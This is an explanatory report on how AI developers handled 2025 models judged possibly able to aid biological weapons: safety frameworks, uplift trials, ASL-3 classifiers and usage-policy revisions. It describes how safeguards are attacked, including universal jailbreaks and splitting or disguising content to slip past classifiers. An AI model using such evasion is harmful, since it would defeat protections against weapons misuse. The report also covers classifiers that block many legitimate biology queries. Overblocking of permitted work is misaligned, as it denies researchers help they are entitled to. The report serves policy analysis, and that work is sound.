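# Usage-policy changes for AI models treated as biologically high-risk in 2025

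## Usage policies, safety frameworks and the biological thresholds of 2025

Companies that offer large AI models to the public publish rules on what customers may do with them. These rules, called usage policies or acceptable use policies, form part of the contract with the customer. In 2025 three developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Google (Gemini), each began to treat a new model as possibly able to help people make biological weapons. In the same year Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their usage policies, including the clauses on weapons. A usage policy is only one of several controls on hazardous requests, and a company can tighten the others without changing it, so the new rules were not necessarily a response to the new danger.

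### What stands between a request and an answer

When a customer asks a chatbot for help with work on a dangerous pathogen, the usage policy is the control that the customer has agreed to. The company writes and publishes it, and a customer who breaks it risks a warning, suspension or the loss of the account. The policy blocks nothing by itself, so someone has to notice the breach and act on it. Companies also revise these policies. On a transparency page dated 28 August 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it regularly updated its usage policy in light of how people were using its models.

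A safety framework governs the company rather than its customers. It lists the dangerous capabilities the company will test for, the level of each that requires stronger safeguards (the capability threshold), and the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements they share include capability thresholds, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and restrictions on how the company deploys the model.

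Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for each model, management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Both companies have written down only internal consequences for breaking their own frameworks. Staff can report violations, and Anthropic's officer must tell the board about any that pose a material risk.

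How much a framework obliges a company to do is disputed. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions OpenAI's text requires and which it only allows or encourages, and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. Parts of the text support this conclusion. OpenAI lists safeguards as examples and does not promise to use any particular one at a launch. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Anthropic reserved a similar option in a footnote. Anthropic (2026) noted that governments have since started to require developers of the most advanced models to publish such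 frameworks, through laws in California and New York and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act.

The other controls work within the conversation. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and customers see the refusal but not the training data behind it. A refusal carries no penalty, so the customer can reword the question and try again. To measure how dangerous a model is, Anthropic tests models without their safety training and OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, neither of which is available to ordinary customers. A capability threshold therefore describes what a model could do without safeguards, for instance if someone stole its weights or found a jailbreak (a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards).

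A classifier is a separate automated system that reads prompts or answers and blocks or flags those in a forbidden category. Anthropic's framework page (2026) still includes an October 2024 plan that describes the design. One set of classifiers scores the answer while the model is writing it. Slower monitoring follows, in which a cheaper model scans the text and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. The company defines the forbidden category, and customers may learn its limits only when a request is blocked. Because a classifier reacts to content, it can block a vaccine researcher who has broken no rule. Companies therefore also offer verified access, which relaxes some blocks for vetted users. Anthropic's 2025 framework allowed this only if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, gave equivalent assurance.

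Staff enforce usage policies with help from automated tools, interpreting flagged conversations and deciding whether to warn or remove the customer. Anthropic's framework also mentions referral to law enforcement where appropriate. The customer sees the decision, but the public learns of it only if the company chooses to report the case.

Usage policies and safety frameworks overlap. In May 2025, Anthropic's baseline, AI Safety Level 2, already included an enforced usage policy, trained refusals and automated detection. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) added a stricter requirement that the company show its safeguards would hold against persistent attempts at misuse, with several layers of defence, tests by people acting as attackers and quick fixes for any weaknesses they found. Meeting this requirement did not call for any change to the wording of the usage policy.

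### The thresholds, and acting before proof

The three companies set their biological thresholds at roughly the same level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, describes the frameworks as converging on "non-expert uplift". Uplift is how much more successful a person is at a task with the model than without it. The thresholds differ in who that person is, which weapons count and what counts as being without the model.

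Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025, and that version was in force when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think came out on 1 August. Version 3.0 followed on 22 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025). The wording below is Google's current definition of the level, taken from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), and may differ from the text that applied to Deep Think. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

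| | Anthropic, "CBRN-3" (May 2025) | OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift level 1" (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| What the help achieves | they can "create/obtain and deploy" weapons | they can create known threats | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
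| Weapons | all four CBRN types | biological and chemical | all four CBRN types |
| Compared with | online resources of 2023 | unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | a world without generative AI |
| What follows | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft | High-standard security, and High-standard misuse safeguards before outside release | a reviewed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable before outside release, and a recommended security level |

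Neither OpenAI's "novice" nor the person in Anthropic's definition is a layperson. Each company compares its model with what people could do at an earlier date, with weaker AI or none, so a new model can cross the threshold even if it adds little to what rival models already offer. Anthropic wrote that it chose this comparison to see how much risk the current generation of models creates, and conceded that it is hard to make in practice.

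Anthropic's document words the threshold in two ways that do not quite match. The summary requires that the model help people create or obtain *and* deploy a weapon. In the appendix's detailed definitions, help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" is enough. Read literally, a model that helped only with production would meet the appendix's threshold but not the summary's. Anthropic also wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and that it kept a confidential list of the capabilities that would make it act. Google's definition relies on an estimate of harm instead. In its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called such estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

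If Anthropic's tests cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below a capability threshold, the company must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic expected that there might be a substantial period in which it could not show that a model was close to the threshold but could not rule out the danger either. It applied this rule to Claude Opus 4, activating ASL-3 without having established that the model had reached CBRN-3.

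OpenAI's rule is looser. Its Safety Advisory Group weighs test results together with other evidence in what the framework calls a "holistic judgment", and the company begins work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before any formal finding. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI forecast that upcoming models would reach High capability. On 19 June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors to o3, a reasoning model, to reach that level. ChatGPT Agent came out four weeks later. As a precaution, OpenAI applied the High safeguards to it and then to GPT-5, without definitive evidence that either could help a novice enough to meet the threshold.

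Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, but it does not mean the model has reached that level.

The label "biologically high-risk" on a 2025 model reflected its developer's decision, and nobody had measured the risk directly. Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic called biology a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

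### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes version 2.0 of its safety framework |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI updates its safety framework to version 2 |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework takes effect |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for the user, and treats it as High capability |
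| 1 August 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and treats it as possibly able to give CBRN uplift |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 under the same precaution as ChatGPT Agent |
| 15 August 2025 | Anthropic announces a revised usage policy |
| 15 September 2025 | Anthropic's revised usage policy takes effect |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes version 3.0 of its safety framework |
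| 29 October 2025 | OpenAI's new usage policy takes effect |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its safety framework with version 3.0 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind publishes version 3.1 of its safety framework |
| 8 July 2026 | Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework takes effect |
| During 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI each revise their usage policies again |

Anthropic announced its new usage policy twelve weeks after releasing Opus 4, and OpenAI's new policy came twelve weeks after GPT-5. OpenAI's changelog lists no revision of its usage policy between 29 January and 29 October 2025, so OpenAI released both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 under the January rules.

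### How Anthropic's framework moved in 2026

The safety frameworks also changed as usage policies did, and the two have diverged. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework was a complete rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to doing the latter alone, reasoning that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace. It has also added public safety goals and a published risk report every three to six months.

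Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the old test of whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons, but narrows the weapons covered from CBRN weapons to "chemical and/or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damages". This excludes nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as chemical and biological ones too limited to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones and exemptions for trusted users, but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. A second threshold covers novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. It applies once a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

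Anthropic now covers radiological and nuclear weapons in a different document. According to its transparency page, updated on 23 July 2026, its voluntary thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, while the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to satisfy California's law and other regulation, covers all four CBRN types (Anthropic, 2026). The usage policy also still names all four, so a customer who asks Claude for help with a radiological device breaks the same rule as in 2025, even though the voluntary framework no longer has a threshold for it.

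OpenAI had already made a similar move in April 2025, when it took nuclear and radiological capabilities off the list it tracks most closely and put them in a research category. It argued that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and that anyone building a weapon would face large physical obstacles. It continued to train its models to refuse requests involving these capabilities. Google kept all four types in its framework, and in April 2026 added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.

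### Five questions for a revised rule

A policy revision is substantive if the company treats some act, person or consequence differently afterwards. Otherwise it is only a change of wording, even if it alters many lines. Readers can tell the two apart by asking five questions.

1. Does the new text cover different acts? A longer list of weapons is weak evidence here. If another clause already forbade help with explosives, adding them to the list beside nuclear weapons forbids nothing new.
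2. Does it require a harmful purpose? Much of biology is dual-use, serving legitimate research and weapons alike. A ban on helping to build a weapon leaves a vaccine laboratory alone, while a ban on certain techniques catches it whatever its intentions.
3. Does it exempt different people? An exemption may sit in the policy itself or in a separate agreement with vetted customers, and the policy's text will show only the first of these.
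4. Does it attach different consequences? The same forbidden act might lead to a blocked answer, a lost account or a report to the authorities.
5. Did the company's practice change with it?

The first four questions can mostly be answered by comparing the old and new texts. The fifth needs other evidence, such as the companies' reports on their models and on the accounts they have closed, and its answer can differ from the rest. A company may rewrite a clause to describe what its classifiers have been blocking for months. It may also change what it blocks overnight without changing the clause, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4.

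## Claude Opus 4 in May 2025: stronger safeguards under an unchanged policy

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 safeguards. In its *System Card* (2025), a report on its tests of both models, the company called the use of ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action", taken because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had passed the CBRN threshold.

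Anthropic decided to use the stronger safeguards before it had the results. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had shown some improvement on tests related to biological weapons, and after that release the company decided to give its next most advanced model the safeguards whether or not they proved necessary. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic wanted to have the safeguards ready before its framework required them and to start finding their flaws. The company also left open a return to ASL-2 if further testing cleared the model. In September 2025 it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 too.

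Anthropic still relied on the tests in keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. One team tested the models and a second team criticised its report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision, after seeing results from many versions of each model.

### The biological tests

The test most directly relevant to the threshold was a controlled trial of uplift. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

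The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The uplift was 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 times for the older Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's threat analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 times and the start of significant additional risk at 5 times.

Opus 4 was therefore under the limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The small groups justify that caution. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on both averages, and if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's score would have meant an uplift of about 2.9, over the limit. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high, below the upper line, so the trial could not have shown that a model posed significant additional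 risk by Anthropic's own measure.

The other tests for the ASL-3 threshold gave mixed results.

| Test | Line that would raise concern | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three days of questioning by Deloitte's biosecurity staff | None; a written judgment | Substantially higher risk in parts of the process, but critical errors that would have stopped many actors |
| Two long virology tasks, which the model carries out itself | Under 50% rules the threshold out; over 80% rules it in | 83% on one, 72% on the other |
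| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as Sonnet 3.7 already was |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Expert level on more than 80% of them | 17 of 33; Sonnet 3.7 managed 18 |
| Designing genetic material that passes suppliers' safety screening | A full design for at least one pathogen | No model completed the task |
| Four sets of general laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

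The virology questions with images could no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, because Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored the experts. Anthropic considered the 33 questions unreliable because people had graded them by hand. The long virology tasks are stronger evidence, and on one of them Opus 4 scored above the cutoff meant to show that a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic wrote only that the scores on the two tasks increased its concern.

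Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model stay at ASL-2 only if it was sufficiently far below the threshold, so a result just inside the limit did not qualify. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4, with an uplift of 1.70 and a score of 55% on the first virology task, did qualify. The company also ruled out ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. On four of six computational biology exercises, Opus 4 scored clearly below the level that would have raised the question of ASL-4.

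All of this evidence was biological, although the CBRN threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic ran no tests of its own for those three. It used analysis by the British and American government AI safety institutes for chemical risks, and relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological risks. That agency tests the models and shares only general results with Anthropic.

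One could argue that the decision was premature, because every participant in the uplift trial made critical errors and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. Anthropic conceded that trials on paper are "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, and that it did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters. It said it had deliberately set its thresholds low to err towards more protection.

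The opposite complaint is that Anthropic assessed its own model. The company set the thresholds, interpreted the results and withheld parts of both as too sensitive to publish, though it shared the full assessment with its outside testing partners. Some critics also accused it at the time of backing away from its safety commitments, and one change fits that charge. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 requirements on theft of model weights so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously the framework had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". It did not affect what customers could ask the model, but it made the new standard easier to meet just before the company first had to meet it.

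### How the safeguards work

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interpreted the requirement to withstand persistent misuse as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get and use a CBRN weapon, and to create significant obstacles to them. It assumed that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Since the model is trained to refuse such requests, this person would need a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in the field and leaves the answers accurate. Anthropic designed the safeguards to make such jailbreaks rare and short-lived.

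The main safeguard is a pair of classifiers, one for the user's prompts and one for the model's answers. To build them, Anthropic first wrote a list of rules, which it calls a constitution, that sorts uses into three groups: forbidden uses, possibly legitimate uses related to the threat, and clearly permissible uses. It then generated artificial prompts and answers for each group and trained language models on them to block harmful exchanges.

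Anthropic added several measures for jailbreaks that get past the classifiers:

- The slower monitoring that follows a conversation cannot stop an answer, but it can reveal that a jailbreak is in use.
- A bug bounty pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. Anthropic worked out that the top payment comes to $520 an hour if a skilled person needs 50 hours to find one.
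- Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen access keys.
- When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations of it and retrains the classifier on them.

The company tested the last of these on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attack exercises. It retrained a classifier on variations of the first half and tested it on the second half, and the share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days.

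Most of the evidence that the classifiers resist jailbreaks comes from an earlier version. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it later deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests, so they might be easier to bypass. In automated tests before release, the deployed classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions.

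A second trial tested how much a successful jailbreak helps. Anthropic split 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model with a jailbreak that an expert had developed. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference, and Anthropic warned against assuming that all jailbreaks degrade a model's answers as much as this one did.

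Anthropic expected that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. This figure is a prediction, and it shows how often the company was willing to tolerate such a jailbreak being available. Anthropic acknowledged that its framework could be read more strictly, as a promise to guard against every path to harm or to block the identified ones completely. It rejected those readings as disportionate, and pointed out that the framework requires quick repairs, which would make no sense if the defences could never fail. Anthropic's reading is fair, though the company is interpreting its own promise.

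The assumption about long guidance is weaker. Anthropic admitted that someone might quickly get a useful plan from the model and then carry it out alone. It thought that a person with weeks to spend would gain far more from continued advice, and noted that the classifiers also try to block short exchanges. However, its own uplift trial had measured such short use, and found that two days with Opus 4 without safeguards raised the quality of a plan two and a half times.

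Anthropic later reported that attackers could get past this first generation of classifiers by breaking up harmful content or disguising it, because the classifiers judged prompts and answers separately. The attacks also made the model less capable, lowering its score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. The size of the drop varied by method, however, and Anthropic concluded that attackers could probably find methods that reduced performance less. It replaced the separate classifiers with a system that evaluates prompts and answers together. Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

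### What the classifiers leave alone

The ASL-3 measures cover much less than the usage policy does. According to Anthropic, they do not address problems unrelated to CBRN weapons, jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or single facts that anyone can look up. The classifiers were even narrower at first. According to a footnote in Anthropic's report on the activation, they initially "focused exclusively on biological weapons", and the company was considering whether to extend them to some other CBRN threats.

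On launch day, Opus 4's protections against requests for help with chemical weapons were its trained refusals and the older ASL-2 monitoring, with no new classifier. News coverage could easily suggest otherwise. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) described the standards as reducing the risk of abuse, including "the development of chemical or nuclear weapons", which is true of ASL-3 as a standard.

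Within biology, however, the classifiers blocked a lot. Before release, Anthropic ran them on two sets of test questions that researchers use to measure hazardous knowledge. They blocked 64.6% of the first, a general set, and 72.3% of the second, which tests practical virology. The virology set already excluded some clearly hazardous material, and a working virologist might well ask the kinds of questions it contains.

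### Wrongly blocked requests and cost

Anthropic has published several figures for how often its classifiers block harmless requests and how much extra computing they need, but these figures measure somewhat different things.

| When | System | Harmless requests affected | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Research version, before any ASL-3 model | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 23.7% |
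| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 at launch | "significantly" fewer than in research; no rate given | "moderate" |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Half as many as at the launch of Opus 4 | No figure given |
| January 2026 | New classifiers, on a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% refused | About 1%, if applied to Opus 4's traffic |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 at launch | Almost all biology queries blocked | No figure given |
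| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 after an update | About 85% fewer biology queries diverted | No figure given |

According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the newer classifiers, the two figures in the first row limited the viability of the original version, so Anthropic had to improve the system before it could sell it. Most of the reduction in compute since then comes from screening in two stages. A check that takes little compute, because it reuses the model's own internal computations, looks at every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with a single classifier that reads every exchange in full.

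The share of harmless requests wrongly flagged when Opus 4 launched can only be estimated. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had cut wrongly flagged requests by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers, and by half since Opus 4 came out. The launch rate was therefore about a fifth of the original rate. If the original rate was the 0.38% in the table, the launch rate was about 0.08%, or one harmless request in 1,300.

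Most people who use Claude never ask about pathogens, so a rate over all traffic hides the effect on biologists. A better indication is Anthropic's experiment with rapid retraining, in which the classifier wrongly blocked 17.9% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, and 21.5% after the company retrained it against new jailbreaks. This was a test system, so the figures do not describe what Opus 4's customers experienced. They do show that a classifier can affect almost no one overall and still block about one in five advanced biology questions, and that retraining it against jailbreaks can increase that share.

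The improvement ended when Anthropic launched a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026 with conservatively tuned safeguards. These triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions across all topics, but biology was heavily affected. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company explained that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries because its tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a weapon. It chose a broad block over delaying the model for weeks or months. Blocked requests now go to a less capable model instead of being refused, which reduces the effect on users. After the August update, Fable 5 still sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable model, and Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

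### 116 days on the old text

Anthropic released Opus 4 under its *Usage Policy* (2024), which had taken effect on 6 June 2024. The policy's weapons clause banned the production and design of "weapons, explosives, dangerous materials" and similar systems, but did not name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not change the policy in May. It announced a replacement in August, in its *Usage policy update* (2025), but the new policy took effect only on 15 September, so the 2024 policy still applied for the first 116 days of the first model under ASL-3. The August announcement summarised changes on cybersecurity, political content, law enforcement and consumer products, and did not mention weapons or ASL-3.

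The old policy already covered biological weapons. Using Claude to develop one broke the weapons clause, and Anthropic also forbade customers to jailbreak the model into producing harmful output without its approval. Anthropic's staff also read the general wording this way. When the company tested Opus 4 on requests that clearly violated the usage policy, it listed "Bioweapons" as one of the policy's topics, although the word did not appear in the public text.

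Those tests also show that the new safeguards improved enforcement of the unchanged policy. Without them, Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of the forbidden requests, a slightly lower rate than Sonnet 3.7, partly because it was better at biology. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response, and the overall rate rose to 98.76%.

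From 22 May a classifier could block the answer to a virologist's ordinary laboratory question, although the policy still allowed it. The new classifiers did not block requests for help with a conventional bomb, which the policy's weapons clause prohibited. The limits users met in practice therefore changed in May without a change in the written policy, and the two did not match. Those limits kept changing as Anthropic retrained its classifiers, and nobody could have followed the changes by reading the policy.

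Anthropic described the change in its published ASL-3 reports, but those reports were not part of what customers had agreed to. The usage policy affected the new safeguards only because Anthropic made a record of complying with it one of the conditions for verified access.

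## Anthropic's weapons clause from 2023 to 2026

The weapons rule that applied to Claude Opus 4's first customers was a single sentence of 23 words. Anthropic replaced it with four items totaling 68 words in September 2025, and with six items totaling about 160 words in November 2026. Most of the added words spell out what the original sentence already covered, but a few change what customers may do. One of those changes, made in 2025, loosened the rule.

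### The four versions

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) listed weapons among illegal or highly regulated goods and services, alongside human trafficking and sports betting. The company renamed the document in 2024, and its *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* described the rewrite as refining and restructuring the policy. ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*, an entry in an archive of companies' terms, quotes the 2025 clause as it stood in the spring of 2026. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026.

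The table splits each version into the acts Anthropic forbids, the things those acts concern, and any conditions for the ban to apply.

| In force from | Acts | Objects | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | Design, market, help distribute, use | Weapons, explosives, dangerous materials, other systems | "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life" |
| 6 June 2024 | Produce, modify, design, market, distribute | As in 2023 | As in 2023 |
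| 15 September 2025, item 1 | Produce, modify, design, acquire | As in 2023 | As in 2023; acquiring only if illegal |
| Item 2 | Design, develop | Processes for weaponising and delivery | For the deployment of weapons |
| Item 3 | Circumvent regulatory controls | Weapons and their precursors | In order to acquire them |
| Item 4 | Synthesise or otherwise develop, including modifications to evade detection or medical countermeasures | High-yield explosives, CBRN weapons, their precursors | None |
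| 12 November 2026, item 1 | Develop, produce, modify, design, test | Weapons, explosives, dangerous materials, the weapons functions of weapons systems, other systems | "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force" |
| Item 2 | Develop, operate | Software or components for testing or operating weapons, such as targeting and fire control | None |
| Item 3 | Arm; develop | Drones, vehicles and other unmanned platforms; delivery systems | None |
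| Item 4 | Acquire, sell, transfer; circumvent licensing, export or other controls | Weapons | Acquiring, selling and transferring only if illegal |
| Item 5 | Design, synthesise, produce, acquire, operate, test, deploy, plan the deployment of | CBRN weapons, explosive devices, their precursors and delivery mechanisms | None |
| Item 6 | Modify, design, test | Biological or chemical agents | In order to adjust or optimise certain properties, such as lethality or transmissibility |

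Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the version history also includes a text effective 26 June 2024. That revision did not change the weapons sentence. The Verge, a technology news site, quoted the old rule in August 2025, and its quotation matches the 6 June 2024 text word for word.

Between 2023 and 2024, Anthropic changed only the verbs in its weapons clause, adding "produce" and "modify" and removing "use". Neither change had much effect, because other clauses covered the missing activities. In 2023, the same list banned instructions for making illegal goods and for committing any type of crime. In 2024, a separate section banned facilitating any act of violence, which covers most ways of using a weapon on someone.

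The condition at the end of the old sentence, "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life", is harder to interpret because it may apply to the whole list or only to "other systems". If it applies only to "other systems", Anthropic banned work on all dangerous materials and all explosives, including those used in quarries. If it applies to the whole list, the ban covers only things made to hurt people. Applying it to the whole list is more natural, since "other" implies that the weapons, explosives and materials before it were also designed to cause harm, but the policy does not settle the question. The ambiguity matters for biology because nobody designed a naturally occurring virus, so the ban would cover it as a dangerous material only if the condition applies just to "other systems".

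### What the 2025 text added

The most visible additions in 2025 were the names of the worst weapons. Items 2 to 4 also added delivery, precursors (the materials used to make a weapon), evading regulatory controls, and modifications that defeat detection or medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs.

Naming CBRN weapons arguably forbade nothing new. The 2024 sentence already covered biological weapons, as Anthropic's staff assumed when they tested Opus 4. It also banned modifying weapons, which includes changing a biological weapon to get past a vaccine. A missile or sprayer built to spread a poison is a system designed to cause harm, so the sentence covered most work on delivery too. The heading above it also covered helping with the "exchange" of weapons, and the next item banned "any illegal activity". Since almost every country outlaws biological and chemical weapons, a customer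 who sought the model's help to get one would have broken at least two parts of the 2024 policy.

The additions on precursors and regulatory controls differ because they cover acts that come before any weapon exists. Many precursors are ordinary industrial chemicals. A person who asked Claude in 2024 how to make one, and gave no sign of wanting a weapon, was not producing a weapon or anything designed to cause harm, and may not have been breaking any law. Item 4 of the 2025 text covers "their precursors" whether or not the customer intends to make a weapon.

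The word "precursor" could be read to cover a chemical only when someone means to make a weapon from it. Anthropic probably intended this reading, which protects industrial chemists. But governments that control precursors list them by substance, whatever the buyer wants them for, so a customer who knows those lists would read the clause more strictly.

Item 3 also goes slightly further than the law. The 2024 ban on illegal activity covered customers who broke a licensing rule. "Circumvent" can also describe arranging a purchase so that the rule does not apply, for instance by splitting an order into parts that need no licence. Whether that is legal depends on the country, but under the 2025 text Anthropic could act on it without having to decide if it was legal.

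The phrase about evading detection is vague, since "detection" could mean a border sensor, a medical test or the safety screening that suppliers of genetic material do on orders. All three matter for biological weapons. But the word "weapons" earlier in the item limits the phrase to weapons, so it added little to the old ban on modifying them.

The 2025 additions changed the policy's substance only slightly. They extended it to making precursors and to avoiding controls by means that are not themselves crimes, conduct that stops short of a weapon and might be lawful. They changed nothing for someone openly seeking a biological weapon.

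### What the 2025 text dropped

In September 2025 Anthropic also replaced "market" and "distribute" in its ban on using Claude for weapons with "illegally acquire". The old ban had no exception for lawful trade, and its 2024 heading covered "illegal or highly regulated" weapons, so it applied to some legal weapons. An arms manufacturer using Claude to write a sales brochure, or a gun shop using it to write a product description, broke the old rule but not the new one.

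Illegal sales remained forbidden. Rijo counts 14 sections of general prohibitions in the 2025 policy and 15 in its successor, and Anthropic describes only one section, on deceptive campaigns, as new. The general ban on breaking the law, which opens the current list, was therefore already in the 2025 policy.

An ordinary reader of the 2025 clause would find nothing in it against advertising a rifle. Anthropic's 2026 revision supports that reading, because it brought selling and transferring weapons back into the clause and forbade them only when they are illegal. Removing a verb may still not have allowed anything, since every section of these policies introduces its list with "This includes". The items are therefore examples, and an act missing from the list could still breach the rule.

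### The August 2025 announcement and The Verge's comparison

Anthropic's announcement of 15 August 2025 summarised the policy changes without mentioning weapons. The company wrote that it wanted to give "greater clarity and detail", and cited feedback from users, changes to its products, new regulation and its enforcement priorities.

The Verge found the change by comparing the two policies. In *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, Roth (2025) reported that the new version names some of the most dangerous weapons that people should not develop with Claude, and that Anthropic had not highlighted this in its post. The article quoted the old clause, so readers could see that a general ban already existed.

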